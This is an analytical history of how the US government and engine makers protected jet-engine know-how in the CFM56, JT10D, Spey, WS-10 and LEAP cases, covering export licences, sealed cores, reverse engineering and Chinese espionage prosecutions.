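There is no story of a locked room for the LEAP, which succeeded the CFM56 and entered airline service in 2016. In an article that CFM International sponsored for its fiftieth anniversary, FlightGlobal explains that each parent company develops and builds its own part of the engine and owns the intellectual property in it. General Electric assembles the cores and ships those for the Airbus version to Safran's factory at Villaroche, near Paris. Safran sends its fans and low-pressure sections to General Electric, which assembles the engines for Boeing. Each company runs its own supply chain. They agree on customers' contract terms and split the revenue equally, but never disclose their costs to each other.

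The same article says the partners "share everything", which seems to conflict with separate ownership. Both can be true if the companies talk fairly openly about what they are developing while each keeps the right to make what it develops. A sealed core is meant to stop the partner from learning about the technology, while ownership lets the partner learn about it but restricts what the partner may do with that knowledge. Ownership works best as protection when both companies expect to be in business, and within reach of the courts, for decades, and these two have renewed their partnership until 2050.

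They may also be working more closely together on the most sensitive parts. The partners' current research programme, RISE, aims for an engine that burns at least 20 percent less fuel. According to FlightGlobal, their engineers are collaborating on it more closely than ever, in areas such as carbon-fibre fan blades and ceramic matrix composites, heat-resistant materials that General Electric supplies for the LEAP. CFM International has an obvious interest in presenting the partnership as harmonious, and the article does not describe what the engineers may exchange. But in the 1970s, joint work on advanced heat-resistant materials would have been close to what Washington most wanted to keep from France.

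### Did the seal work?

American officials feared that the core would help the Soviet Union, shorten the American lead over France and turn Snecma into a stronger competitor. The 1976 study offers some early reassurance about the Soviet risk. It reported no evidence that other members of COCOM, the committee through which Western governments, including France's, coordinated their export controls, had passed American technology to communist countries without permission. But the first CFM56 had run in France only eighteen months earlier, which by the officials' own reasoning about lead time was too soon for any benefit to show. There is no well-known case since then of a Soviet engine benefiting from Snecma's access to the core. This is some evidence against a leak, but much weaker evidence than a search of Soviet archives would provide, since a successful leak of test data might never become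 public.

The effect on the American lead over France is harder to judge. Snecma did build a more advanced military core in the M88, and its engineers may have learned from years of working beside General Electric. Lasserre instead attributes the French breakthrough in civil engines above all to skills that companies had gained from military work, and says the same was true of all the world's large engine makers. This is plausible, since Snecma had designed fighter engines before the CFM56 existed. But Lasserre was an official in the French engine programme and many of his contributors had worked for Snecma, so they had little reason to credit an American partner. He says himself that historians should examine the material more critically.

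Snecma learned much that the seal was never meant to stop, including how to certify an airliner engine with an American partner, build it in very large numbers and support it around the world. Flanigan had warned Nixon that the venture would strengthen Snecma in the long run, and according to Lasserre, Snecma was one of the four large Western engine makers by 1990. But much of that strength went into a joint product. General Electric has earned half the revenue from CFM engines, so Snecma's rise has cost General Electric less than it cost Pratt & Whitney, whose engines the CFM56 displaced.

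How long the core had to stay sealed depends on what the seal was meant to prevent. Officials estimated five to ten years for a new engine, so a core that the air force had chosen in 1970 would have lost much of its novelty by about 1980. The strict procedure probably covered most of that decade. General Electric has controlled the core's design and manufacture for more than fifty years, long after the original restrictions could have had much to do with it.

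The difficulty of making a core has probably protected General Electric more than the difficulty of looking inside one. Airlines and repair shops have had ample opportunity to take the core apart since 1982, and General Electric is still the supplier. The locked room would have been most useful in the first few years, when the design was new and few people outside the company had seen it. It may also have helped in Washington, where the Defense Department had complained in 1973 that the plan lacked adequate physical safeguards.

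## Pratt and Whitney with Rolls-Royce, 1976: listed techniques instead of a sealed core

Snecma accepted a sealed core partly because it had little technology to offer General Electric in return. In 1976 Pratt & Whitney asked the US government for permission to work with Rolls-Royce on a competitor to the CFM56. Rolls-Royce, a British manufacturer, already designed and built its own large airliner engines, and neither company would agree to shut it out of the core. To approve the venture, officials had to decide which knowledge about the core needed protecting and write rules for each piece.

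### The partners and their agreement

The companies called the engine the JT10D and planned it for 20,000 to 30,000 pounds of thrust. According to the papers in Connor's file, Pratt & Whitney would contribute 54 percent of both the investment and the work. Rolls-Royce would have a 34 percent share, MTU of Germany 10 percent, and Fiat of Italy 2 percent. Pratt & Whitney would control the joint company that sold the engine.

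Rolls-Royce would develop the fan and, inside the core, the combustor and the fixed vanes that aim hot gas at the high-pressure turbine. These vanes meet the gas at its hottest, so keeping them cool requires some of the most sensitive knowledge in the engine. Under the draft agreement, each partner also had to offer the others the most advanced information it could legally share for the job. If one partner withdrew or went bankrupt, the others could keep using its technology worldwide without paying and license it to other companies.

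Scowcroft and Seidman advised President Ford that Rolls-Royce was one of the world's three big engine makers and would reject a subordinate role. Pratt & Whitney didn't want Rolls-Royce in that role either, because it expected to receive as much technical help as it gave. The British government, which owned Rolls-Royce, treated the licence as a major issue between the two countries, and Prime Minister Harold Wilson had raised it on a visit in May 1975. The British embassy later reminded Washington that jet engine technology had usually gone from Britain to the United States. The Englishman Frank Whittle had invented the jet engine, and American firms had built British designs under licence in the 1950s.

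The government also had a weaker claim on this core than on the F101's. Pratt & Whitney was paying for the JT10D itself. The company had benefited from publicly funded research over the years, but officials decided not to demand recoupment. They could not trace the new engine to any one programme, and they feared that a demand would prompt the British to make one too.

### Know-how above products

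Six days before Pratt & Whitney applied for its licence, the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976) advised the Pentagon that the United States was protecting the wrong things. It is better known as the Bucy report, after J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments, who chaired the task force. The task force studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors, and concluded that control of design and manufacturing know-how was vital to the American lead and that everything else was secondary.

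Bucy's group found that taking a product apart was "rarely an effective technique" for discovering how its maker currently designs and manufactures it. Officials should therefore judge a finished product by what its owner could do with it, and give the closest scrutiny to exports that involve teaching. The group ranked 17 ways of transferring technology, and rated complete factories, licences with extensive teaching and joint ventures as highly effective in all four industries. Trade exhibits, commercial literature and sales of products without detailed maintenance data ranked lowest.

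The group based its ranking on how active the seller was, and admitted that the ranking was somewhat arbitrary. In an active relationship, the recipient asks for specific information, applies it, runs into something new and asks again, often for several years. In a single sale, the buyer gets one object and can't go back to the seller with questions.

The group also had a theory about when to release technology. Most technology improves in small steps, and a country that is behind will gradually catch up even under strict controls, because it makes its own improvements and picks up the leader's discoveries, while the leader has to find each new step without such help. Controls on this kind of technology can only delay the catching up, so the official's task is to wait to release it until the remaining gap hardly matters. A conceptual breakthrough deserves stricter protection, since few people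 understand it at first. But if a country hands over many years of small improvements at once, the recipient can jump ahead as far as it would with a breakthrough.

The Defense Department used this last point against the JT10D. It thought Pratt & Whitney's manufacturing techniques gave American engines a lead of five to seven years, and that releasing them together would give Rolls-Royce such a jump. But Bucy's group had concentrated on Communist countries and considered allies only as routes by which know-how might reach them. The interagency group studying the JT10D was divided over whether the United States should also try to stay ahead of Britain, a question Bucy's group had not answered.

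The makeup of the Bucy group gives some reason for caution about its findings. A General Electric vice president chaired its jet engine subcommittee, and Pratt & Whitney's head of engineering was a member. Both companies stood to gain from looser controls on finished engines. But the findings did not simply favour the industry, because both companies also wanted joint ventures with European firms, and the group said such ventures needed tight control.

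Later critics mostly objected to how the government ran the controls. GAO's *Export Controls*, a 1979 report by Congress's auditors, described the process for deciding what to control as unwieldy and slow, and said controls would work only if other governments whose firms had similar technology applied them too. *NAS Panel Calls for Reform of US Export Controls* cites a consultant to a later National Academy of Sciences panel, who said the panel's general view was that much of what the Defense Department was trying to control was impractical. Around 1990, the aircraft subpanel of the National Academies, which agreed with Bucy about know-how, complained that the system still did not prioritize processes over products. One reason may be that customs officers can inspect shipments of engines but not know-how shared in conversation.

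### How know-how escapes a joint programme

The Defense Department sent its own team to assess Rolls-Royce before it took a final position. Ray Standahar, a propulsion specialist at the Pentagon who had sat on Bucy's jet engine subcommittee, led the visit. His task force sorted the ways of transferring engine technology into four channels, from the least revealing to the most:

1. Sale of hardware. The buyer has to put considerable effort into reverse engineering it.
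2. Sale of manufacturing drawings. The buyer can make particular parts but does not learn how to design them.
3. Licensing of materials data, specifications and manufacturing methods. The buyer learns more, and may need less time to reverse engineer the rest.
4. Joint development and production. The partners have to show each other the details of design, testing and management.

General Electric and Snecma were developing an engine together, but Snecma received the core itself only as sealed hardware. The JT10D agreement would have put much of the core into the fourth channel.

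Officials in the interagency group described three routes by which know-how would leave the programme even if everyone meant to follow the rules. First, authorised exchanges would lead to others, because a commercial project constantly creates reasons to share a little more than the plan allows. Second, the draft agreement put engineers from all four companies into common design, development and production teams, where they would naturally share what they knew. The officials thought it impossible to estimate how much would escape this way.

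The third way know-how could leak was through technical trouble, since officials expected Pratt & Whitney to send in its experts if a partner's difficulties threatened the programme. Other members of the group replied that Rolls-Royce would do the same for Pratt & Whitney. Each company had already solved problems for the other during preliminary design. Their reply is a good argument that the arrangement was fair but a poor one that it protected secrets, because American know-how would still leak even if the United States received some in exchange. Whether the exchange was worthwhile for the United States depended on how much Rolls-Royce had to offer.

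### How far behind was Rolls-Royce?

Standahar's team had very little time to find out. It received its instructions on 29 June 1976, visited Rolls-Royce's plants at Derby and Bristol between 2 and 6 July, and dated its report 7 July. It compared the company with American industry in several areas:

| Area | Rolls-Royce's position, as the team saw it |
|---|---|
| Compressors | Several years behind, and unlikely to cut the gap below four to six years without help |
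| Turbine cooling | Production engines about 200 °F (110 °C) cooler than the hottest American ones, with methods from the early 1960s |
| Directionally solidified turbine castings | Two to four years behind |
| Turbine discs made from metal powder | At least four years behind |
| Hot die forging | No capability, and at least five years behind |
| Electron beam welding, drilling of cooling holes, turbine aerodynamics | About equal |

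The team concluded that virtually all the critical advanced technology would go from Pratt & Whitney to Rolls-Royce. It conceded that the first version of the JT10D, with about 24,000 pounds of thrust, might be built with technology that both companies already had. Later versions worried the team more, because the partners wanted to raise the thrust to around 30,000 pounds and would probably need newer American methods.

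These estimates look more precise than the visit could justify. The team saw some development work at Bristol but never saw Rolls-Royce's production lines, despite asking repeatedly. Its comparison of materials and manufacturing assumed that the company had told it everything, but its own notes suggest that the company had not. When the team asked about a new kind of combustion, the engineers at Bristol fell silent just when they seemed to have something to say. Rolls-Royce was discussing its future with officials from a competitor's government, so it had good reasons to hold things back, and doing so would have made it look further behind than it was.

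Before the visit, NASA had judged the two companies basically competitive, with Pratt & Whitney probably slightly ahead overall. Both had more advanced technology than the JT10D would use, since the design reflected early-1970s technology and would be out of date by the time production began. NASA expected Pratt & Whitney to gain valuable knowledge from the venture. It also thought the company could exchange finished designs and hardware with Rolls-Royce without revealing how it designed and made the most advanced parts.

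A member of Standahar's own team also dissented. Adrian Forney, an engine specialist at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), compared Pratt & Whitney's JT9D with Rolls-Royce's RB211, the two companies' large engines in airline service. Both shut down in flight about 0.3 to 0.4 times per thousand hours. The RB211 had entered service two years later and accumulated flying time more slowly, so Forney inferred that Rolls-Royce was quick to solve problems. He also found that the JT10D's planned performance was essentially the same as that of the newest versions of both engines, and he considered it an existing level of technology in a new size.

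The two sides disagreed partly because Standahar's team asked what each company could do at its best, while NASA and Forney gave more weight to what this particular engine required. Forney's shutdown rates weaken the claim that Rolls-Royce had nothing to teach, but they do not refute the team's findings about casting and forging, because an engine can be reliable without the newest manufacturing methods.

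Scowcroft and Seidman gave Ford a softened version of the argument. They told him that the task force expected a mainly one-way flow if the partners adopted more advanced technology, and that the risk of a net loss seemed acceptably small. They did not tell him that the task force thought the partners would probably use more advanced technology.

### The choice of restrictions

The advisers gave Ford four options: approve the licence as requested, approve it with conditions, reserve development and production of the core for Pratt & Whitney, or refuse. The third option would have come close to the French terms and left Paris no excuse to ask for better ones. But both companies would have rejected it, so it was in effect a refusal, though one easier to explain to the British.

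The interagency study had already divided conditional approval into three versions, which it called 2A, 2B and 2C. NASA thought the important difference between them was Rolls-Royce's part in the core:

| | 2A | 2B | 2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolls-Royce's work on the core | Shared design, with free exchange up to an agreed level of technology | Its own parts, with only the information they required | No part in design or development |
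| Release of detailed manufacturing instructions | After the first flight rating tests | After a period set by the government | After certification, case by case |
| Early supporters | State, Commerce | NASA; Treasury, which would accept something closer to 2A | Defense, provisionally |

On 24 June the Defense Department leaned towards 2C. Two weeks later it accepted its task force's finding that the exchange would be one-sided, but said the programme could go ahead with safeguards. By then every agency supported some form of conditional approval. According to a note among the White House papers, the decision also had major political implications for Connecticut, Pratt & Whitney's home state, and 1976 was an election year. Ford approved the licence with conditions on 21 July.

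### What replaced the seal

One of the conditions was a technological baseline, like the one in General Electric's 1971 licence. Versions 2A and 2C defined it mainly as the technology in Pratt & Whitney engines qualified before 1 January 1975, plus one newer compressor. Anything beyond the approved level, and any advanced version of the JT10D, needed new permission. The government could therefore decide again at the point when Standahar's team expected the partners to need newer technology.

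Even below the baseline, Ford's conditions let the companies share the core's advanced design methods and manufacturing know-how only as far as each participant needed them for its own tasks. The drafts called the most sensitive material "how-to" instructions and named some of the techniques this covered. One was directional solidification, in which a foundry makes the crystals in a turbine blade grow along its length, so that few of the weak boundaries between crystals lie across the direction of the load. It was a step towards the single-crystal blade. Under 2A and 2C, the foundry had to cast, heat-treat and inspect the raw blades in the United States.

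Another technique was powder metallurgy, used for turbine discs. Manufacturers turn an alloy into fine powder, then press it into solid metal under heat and high pressure, which gives the metal a more even structure than a large casting has. Like a sealed core, but on a smaller scale, the drafts protected the process by letting Pratt & Whitney export solid ingots and billets made from the powder while withholding the instructions for making them. Rolls-Royce could have measured the metal and cut parts from it, but would have had to work out for itself how to make more.

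In an appendix to their agreement, each partner listed the proprietary and patented technology it valued most, under the name "Crown Jewels". Ford's conditions barred the transfer of data on these items without the government's approval in all cases. The State Department had wanted this rule to apply only if Pratt & Whitney left the venture or declined to develop a later version, which suggests that the department was worried mainly about partners inheriting the company's secrets.

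The conditions allowed only Pratt & Whitney and Rolls-Royce to design the core and integrate it into the engine. Pratt & Whitney had to protect the technology from the other partners, MTU and Fiat, which did not need it for their work. Officials also considered Fiat the most likely source of a leak to the Soviet Union, because they thought the Communist Party might soon enter the Italian government. As in the French case, the conditions required agreements with the partners' governments barring transfers to third countries.

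Compliance with these rules was much harder to check than a locked room. The Commerce Department had warned that 2B, which Ford's limit on know-how closely resembled, would be unenforceable in practice. A panel of officials still had to negotiate the exact level of technology and each company's role, but Ford wanted to avoid a "continuing, intrusive role" for the government once work began. His conditions also omitted the provision in 2A and 2C for keeping an Air Force laboratory informed of exports of core technology.

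The arrangement therefore relied heavily on Pratt & Whitney. Scowcroft and Seidman thought this was safe because the company had commercial reasons to limit what a competitor saw. The Defense Science Board gave this view some support. It had found that companies' reluctance to share secrets was an ineffective safeguard in three of the four industries it examined. Jet engines were the exception because the industry had few suppliers, long development times and heavy investment. But the Board then cited a recent incident, which it did not name, as a sign that engine makers were no longer so different from companies in the other industries.

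### Why a temperature limit failed

The US government had already tried a simpler rule. In June 1973, a few days after Nixon approved the CFM56, the State Department let Pratt & Whitney share general information with its future partners. Under that licence and its later amendments, the company could not share design details of the high-pressure compressor and turbine. It also needed government approval to exceed a "red line" of 2,485 °F (about 1,360 °C) for the gas entering the turbine rotor.

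Standahar's team called the temperature limit "a poor and totally ineffective approach". It restricted how hot the partners ran the engine, but the blades inside could be capable of much higher temperatures. The limit seemed sensible because hotter turbines generally need better technology, and it gave officials one number to check. Governments have since relied on the amount of computing used for training in much the same way, to decide which AI models to control.

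According to the team's notes, the F101 engine had a red line of about 2,600 °F (1,430 °C), but its turbine used basically the same cooling design as experimental engines, which gave it a potential of 3,400 °F (1,870 °C). General Electric had simplified the cooling and rated the turbine lower to save money and make it last longer. A partner who learned to make those blades could have obeyed a 2,600 °F limit and still acquired a design capable of running perhaps 800 °F hotter.

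Standahar's team objected even more strongly to the clause that required partners to offer their most advanced information, and wanted that clause removed. It preferred to release sensitive technology on a timetable. It considered advanced technology short-lived, provided that the United States kept funding work on its replacement, so officials could set a date after which a given technique no longer needed protection. The team wanted one office in the Defense Department to handle the releases.

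### What became of the JT10D

Rolls-Royce left the venture, MTU stayed, and Pratt & Whitney turned the JT10D into the PW2000. The reason for the split is uncertain. An anonymous forum contributor, Deleted member 2278, suggests in *Pratt & Whitney Rolls-Royce 1970s joint venture* that competition law had blocked a linked project between the two companies on another engine, the RB.401, but this is only a guess. There is no clear sign that the American conditions drove Rolls-Royce away.

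By October 1978 the two companies were competing to power the same aircraft. British Airways and Eastern Air Lines had chosen a version of Rolls-Royce's RB211 for 40 new Boeing 757s. *Rolls-Royce will Power New Boeing 757* (1978) valued the order at more than £300 million, including options and spares. Boeing offered the 757 with either the RB211 or Pratt and Whitney's PW2000, according to the trade magazine Aircraft Commerce. Rolls-Royce has delivered more than 1,250 of the later version of its engine, according to its product page, *RB211-535E4*.

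Standahar's team may have been right about how far behind Rolls-Royce was in 1976, despite the RB211's later success. The team expected the gap in compressors to last at least four to six years without American help, and the 757 entered service in 1983, seven years after the visit, so Rolls-Royce could have caught up in time. But if so, refusing the licence would have protected the lead for only a few years. Pratt & Whitney's rules for working with an equal partner on a core also never had a proper test, because Rolls-Royce left the partnership.

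The 757 needed about 40,000 pounds of thrust, far more than the original JT10D would have produced. This left the CFM56 with little competition in its own size. NASA had predicted this would happen if the JT10D did not go ahead. The four partners of 1976 later tried again, joining a Japanese consortium in International Aero Engines, whose V2500 competed with the CFM56 on the Airbus A320.

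## Western engines sold to China: Spey, CFM56 and LEAP

In December 1975, Rolls-Royce sold China the right to manufacture the Spey, a British military jet engine. China has since also bought well over a thousand Western airliner engines. It has had stronger reasons to copy them than an ordinary airline would, because its own engines were poor and few governments would sell it better military ones. If owning an engine were enough to learn how to make it, China would probably have learned quickly.

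### The Spey

The British engine was the Spey 202, a turbofan with an afterburner, which gives extra thrust by burning fuel in the exhaust. COCOM, the Western export control committee, barred its sale to communist countries, so the British prime minister, Edward Heath, wrote to Nixon in April 1973 asking for his approval.

In *Memorandum From the President's National Security Adviser (Kissinger) to President Nixon*, Kissinger advised against openly approving the Spey sale to China. Washington required communist buyers to certify that sensitive goods were for peaceful purposes, which was impossible for a fighter engine with an afterburner. Kissinger thought open approval would probably destroy COCOM. He proposed talks between British and American experts instead, and Nixon signed a letter proposing them on 12 June, eight days after approving the CFM56 licence with its sealed core.

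Kissinger privately wanted the sale to go through. "For reasons of our own we want to strengthen China," he told the British ambassador on 10 July, presumably thinking of the Soviet Union. The Defense Department opposed the sale. *Memorandum From Helmut Sonnenfeldt of the National Security Council Staff* warned Kissinger that the British had already decided to sell, and that the American delegation to COCOM would oppose them strongly unless told otherwise. Kissinger wrote at the top of the memo that State and Defense should "oppose low key".

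In the same summer, Washington insisted on a sealed core for a French airliner engine and quietly tolerated the sale of a complete fighter engine to China. The Spey was British, so the United States had less say over it, and Kissinger had a strategic reason to help China. But in their memoranda, he and Sonnenfeldt treated the deal only as a sale of hardware and did not discuss whether China would learn to make engines.

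The companies signed the contract two years later, in December 1975. In February of that year, *ARMS DEALS WITH CHINA* (1975), an article in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, had relayed a British report that "a huge Rolls-Royce deal" to set up a Spey factory in China was in doubt because Britain had restricted arms sales to China as part of a trade deal with the Soviet Union. Britain went ahead outside COCOM, where several governments, including that of the United States, had raised reservations.

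*Powering Proliferation*, a study by Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues for the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the Spey sale to 1976 and says it included production machinery as well as the rights. China therefore got something close to the complete factories and licences with teaching that the Defense Science Board had ranked as the most effective ways to transfer technology. People expected China to start producing the engine, as the WS-9, in about ten years, but it took about thirty.

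The date depends on what counts as success. Holderness and colleagues also write that the line did not produce homegrown engines until 2013, which would mean it took 37 years. StrategyPage's *China Builds A Legal Rolls Royce That Works* (2010), a less reliable source, says China perfected the engine around 2009. It also says the Chinese tried and failed to copy the Spey before settling matters with Rolls-Royce, which is odd because they already had a licence to make it.

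Some of the delay had little to do with the difficulty of the work. The JH-7, the fighter-bomber that needed the engine, entered service only around 2000. Rolls-Royce also kept supplying China after the Western arms embargo of 1989, which the British government interpreted as allowing component exports, so the Chinese factory was under less pressure to make everything itself. But China still needed three decades, even with the rights, the machines and the manufacturer's help, and someone with only a finished Spey would presumably have found it harder.

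### Did China's WS-10 come from the CFM56?

China used the WS-10 to begin replacing Russian engines in its fighters. Many accounts say its designers copied the core of the CFM56, which was based on the core of the B-1 bomber's engine. If so, China obtained through an ordinary sale the technology that General Electric had kept from Snecma in a locked room.

The terms of that sale are in the Cox Report, the findings of the U.S. House Select Committee (1999) that investigated China's acquisition of American military technology. China legally bought two CFM56s in 1983, ostensibly to see whether they could replace the engines on its British-built Trident airliners. At the Defense Department's insistence, the licence came with conditions:

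- General Electric would transfer no technical data with the engines.
- The Chinese would not take them apart.
- If work on the Tridents had not begun within a year of the engines' arrival, the manufacturer would buy them back.

The Chinese also offered to do the work at a commercial aircraft plant in Shanghai, where General Electric's staff could watch. But nothing physically stopped the buyer from opening the engines elsewhere. China later said a fire had destroyed them. The committee thought it more likely that China had broken the conditions and reverse engineered part of the CFM56 for use in combat aircraft.

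A fire was a convenient reason for not returning the engines, but the committee did not name the WS-10 or describe any Chinese part that matched an American one. It also wrongly said that China had obtained the hot section of the F404 fighter engine by buying the LM2500, an industrial gas turbine. General Electric developed the LM2500 from an airliner engine, the CF6.

Two later writers connect the engine directly to the WS-10. Weng's *OLD JANE'S ARTICLE ABOUT WS-10*, a report for the defence publisher Jane's, describes the WS-10's history up to 2005. Bjorn's *The Chinese aircraft engine industry* is an aviation column that also discusses it. Both disagree with the committee about the date and extent of the borrowing, and Holderness and colleagues give the WS-10 a different origin.

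| Account | When China had the CFM56 | Where the WS-10 came from |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. House Select Committee | Bought two in 1983 | Not discussed; China probably copied part of the CFM56 for some combat engine |
| Weng | Acquired in 1982 | An older Chinese engine, the WS-6, with support from the CFM56 and from Russian experts and technology |
| Bjorn | Could examine it in 1986 | A core "modeled after the CFM56" |
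| Holderness and colleagues | Not mentioned | Technology from the Russian Su-27 fighter |

Weng reports that in 1989 the WS-10's designers listed three problems they had to solve, and one was a high-pressure compressor with seven stages, or rows of spinning blades. This counts against a straight copy, because the CFM56 and the AL-31F, the Su-27's engine, both have nine stages, and engineers reproducing either core would not have needed to develop a seven-stage compressor. The other two problems were a short combustor and turbine blades cooled by a film of air. The CFM56 already had both, so dismantling one could have shown the Chinese a solution to each problem, but they still treated both as unsolved several years after they had the engines.

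The evidence for copying is thin, and the public record supports influence at most. Chinese engineers may well have opened the two engines and learned what they could. Russian help was probably more useful because it included advice from engineers. Holderness and colleagues describe Russian engineers advising inside Chinese factories, as well as complete assembly lines for the Su-27. In 2019, a senior Russian official complained that China had been copying Russian engines and aircraft without permission.

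China soon had many more CFM56s than the two engines of 1983. Chinese airlines took delivery of their first CFM56-powered Boeing 737s in 1985, and by 2005 they were operating more than 1,075 of the engines, according to GE's *A 20-Year Success Story* (2005). In 1991 General Electric reportedly signed a contract for the Shenyang Aero-Engine Corporation to make CFM56 parts. One source cited by the U.S. House Select Committee said that Shenyang had set up manufacturing and quality systems to meet American airworthiness standards. Shenyang is also the home of the WS-10. Its workers may have learned more from the contract than they could have from a dismantled engine, since they had to make parts that an American customer would accept.

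Despite this access, progress was slow. An engine failed in flight in July 2004, and in 2011 the factories still struggled to keep quality consistent as they increased production. StrategyPage's *China Finally Masters Jet Engines* (2020) counts at least seven variants in five types of Chinese fighter by 2020, about forty years after work on the WS-10 began, by Weng's dating.

### An engine China stopped buying

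In 1989 the American company Allied Signal applied to sell China the Garrett TFE731, a small turbofan, for the K-8 military trainer. The U.S. House Select Committee reports that the licences allowed the sale but barred the company from sharing design and manufacturing data. The second licence also barred it from sharing procedures for repairing and overhauling the hot section.

In 1991 the Commerce Department lifted all controls on the engine after accepting Allied Signal's claim that the engine's digital controller was not the "full authority" type that the rules still covered. The Defense Department disagreed, and in July 1992 its export officials learned from a diplomatic cable that the company was negotiating to produce the engine jointly in China. They feared that the production methods would almost inevitably reach China's cruise missile programme, and got the decision reopened. The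 agencies eventually conceded the point about the controller and allowed the engines to be exported, but told Allied Signal that they would refuse a licence for joint production.

China had received 59 engines by 1996. It then stopped ordering them, and the committee concluded that China had mainly wanted the ability to make them. This is quite good evidence that China did not expect to gain that ability from the engines themselves, although it also had an alternative, the Ukrainian-designed AI-25, which it could make under licence and used in the K-8 instead. The United States had kept its own know-how out of the deal, but China still learned to make a small turbofan.

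### The LEAP-1C

The C919, an airliner that the Chinese state company Comac built to compete with the Boeing 737 and Airbus A320, is the largest recent test. Comac chose the LEAP engine in 2009, and the C919's version is called the LEAP-1C. General Electric needs an American export licence to supply the engine.

In early 2020 the Trump administration considered refusing the next licence. Some officials feared that China would take the engines apart and use what it learned in the CJ-1000A, the engine it was developing to replace them. General Electric reportedly answered that copying an engine was harder than the officials thought, and that China already had engines it could try to copy.

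Trump settled the matter on other grounds. New Haven Biz's *GE dodges a bullet in Trump's battle with China* reports that he discussed the engines by telephone with his commerce and defence secretaries, then complained on Twitter about the use of national security as an "excuse" and warned that orders would go elsewhere. General Electric confirmed on 7 April that it had the licence, according to Forecast International's *US Gives Green Light for LEAP Engine Export to China* (2020). Trump's warning was weaker than it sounded, because the LEAP's main rival came from Pratt & Whitney, another American company. Comac therefore had few alternatives in the short run, though it had the CJ-1000A in the longer run.

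The LEAP-1C and the version on the Airbus A320neo have the same published pressure ratio, cruise fuel consumption and proportion of air flowing around the core. This casts doubt on some industry reports that the manufacturers left their most advanced technology out of the LEAP-1C for fear of theft, and that it is closer to an improved CFM56. If they did leave something out, it does not seem to have reduced the engine's performance much.

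In May 2025 the Commerce Department suspended exports of the LEAP engines during a wider trade dispute, and it restored them in July. The suspension was meant to put pressure on China and had little to do with reverse engineering. AVweb's *U.S. Resumes Sale Of Airliner Engines To China* notes that the C919 relied entirely on foreign engines. Mexico Business News' *US Lets GE Resume Jet Engine Exports to China’s COMAC* adds that the aircraft depends on foreign suppliers for much else, including its flight controls, navigation systems, wheels and brakes. Washington could therefore stop Comac from completing aircraft even if it had kept nothing about the LEAP secret. But each suspension gives China another reason to replace the engine, and analysts expected China to speed up its own work.

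Since then the companies have moved further into China. In May 2026, GE Aerospace announced in *SSAMC becomes first CFM LEAP Premier MRO shop in China* (2026) that a company in Sichuan, 60 percent owned by Air China and 40 percent by CFM International, would maintain and overhaul LEAPs, which includes opening the core. In 1991 the Defense Department had insisted that China not receive the hot section overhaul procedures for a much simpler engine.

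### What a copier can and cannot get from an engine

Measuring a blade from a LEAP or a CFM56 gives a copier one set of dimensions, but not the maker's tolerances or which variations would break the blade after 5,000 hours. The copier has to learn these from his own trials, and a mistake in the cooling or the alloy may not show until the engine has run for months.

Building an engine also requires machine tools, and Holderness and colleagues report that Chinese engine factories still import the most complex ones, which move a part or cutter along five or seven axes. They think China lacks know-how rather than money, and cite a 2017 report in which Chinese analysts blamed the country's lag on imitation. They estimate that Chinese engines last at best a quarter as long as Western ones and have historically been about thirty years behind.

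But copying sometimes works. During the Vietnam War several American Firebee drones came down over China, and in 1965 Chinese engineers began to copy their engine, the Teledyne J69. Nobody had sold them the engine or taught them how to build it. They had a version running on the ground in 1971, and the U.S. House Select Committee says it later powered an anti-ship missile. However, the J69 was a small, fairly simple turbojet, and a missile engine only has to work once, for less than an hour. An airliner's core is hard to copy mostly because it has to last for thousands of flights.

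A poor copy can also be useful. An airline would not accept an engine that wears out four times as fast as its rivals', but an air force might if the alternative were depending on Russia. Hardware can also save copiers time by showing them which designs work, especially if they have other sources of know-how. The National Academies subpanel doubted that a buyer could make an acceptable duplicate, and this has held up for airliner engines, where regulators and airlines decide what is acceptable. It is less reassuring about military engines, and it may not apply to distillation, which a rival can do without a foundry.

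### What the spies were after

In two criminal cases made public in October 2018, American prosecutors accused Chinese intelligence officers of trying to steal aircraft engine technology. One of the accused, Xu Yanjun, worked for the Jiangsu branch of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. In 2017 his contacts invited a General Electric engineer to give a talk at a university in Nanjing, and Xu later asked the engineer how the company designed its composite fan blades and the casing around them. By then the engineer was cooperating with the FBI. Belgian police arrested Xu in April 2018 when he travelled to Belgium for a meeting, and an American jury convicted him in 2021.

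Fan blades are the most accessible part of an engine. Chinese airlines already flew General Electric engines with composite blades, so Xu's service could presumably have obtained a blade to cut up, but it also wanted the engineer. Holderness and colleagues say that Xu looked for experts who would both supply manufacturing data and talk to Chinese engineers. He wanted the kind of active relationship that the Defense Science Board had rated above a simple sale.

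In the second case, prosecutors charged two other Jiangsu officers and eight alleged accomplices with hacking aerospace companies between 2010 and 2015. One target was a French manufacturer that had an office in Suzhou, near Shanghai, and was developing an airliner engine with an American partner. The indictment does not name the companies or the engine, but the description fits Safran, General Electric and the LEAP. Two of the accused worked in the Suzhou office, and one allegedly used a USB stick to infect a company computer in January 2014. The hackers also allegedly broke into American companies that made parts for the engine. Prosecutors noted that a Chinese state company was working on a comparable engine at the time. No court has tested these allegations, because the defendants appear to have stayed in China.

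This second case is weaker evidence that finished engines are hard to learn secrets from. The LEAP first ran in September 2013 and entered service in 2016, so for most of the period there was no engine to buy. The hackers may have wanted the information early. Xu's approach is stronger evidence, because blades of the type he asked about had been flying for two decades.

Theft does not seem to have solved China's problem either. In a third case, an American jury convicted Xiaoqing Zheng, a General Electric engineer, in 2022 of conspiring to steal turbine sealing technology for China's benefit. Holderness and colleagues find that Chinese companies have had trouble using stolen designs in their own manufacturing because they lack people with decades of experience. However, outsiders may not know about the thefts that helped most.

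### How far behind is the CJ-1000A?

The CJ-1000A is the best measure of how long the Western lead in airliner engines has lasted, because its makers designed it for the same aircraft as the LEAP-1C. China SignPost (2011) reported that the company responsible planned to spend $1.5 billion on engine research over the next five years. President Ford's advisers had estimated in 1976 that a new engine would cost $1 billion, or roughly $4 billion in 2011 money, so China was trying to catch up on a budget that would have been tight for an experienced manufacturer.

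The company assembled its first complete engine at the end of 2017, and according to Chinese reports, it was flying on a test aircraft by 2023. The C919 entered service in May 2023 with LEAP engines, which were still its only option in the summer of 2025. If the CJ-1000A reached airlines in 2027, it would arrive 11 years after the first LEAP and 45 years after the first CFM56.

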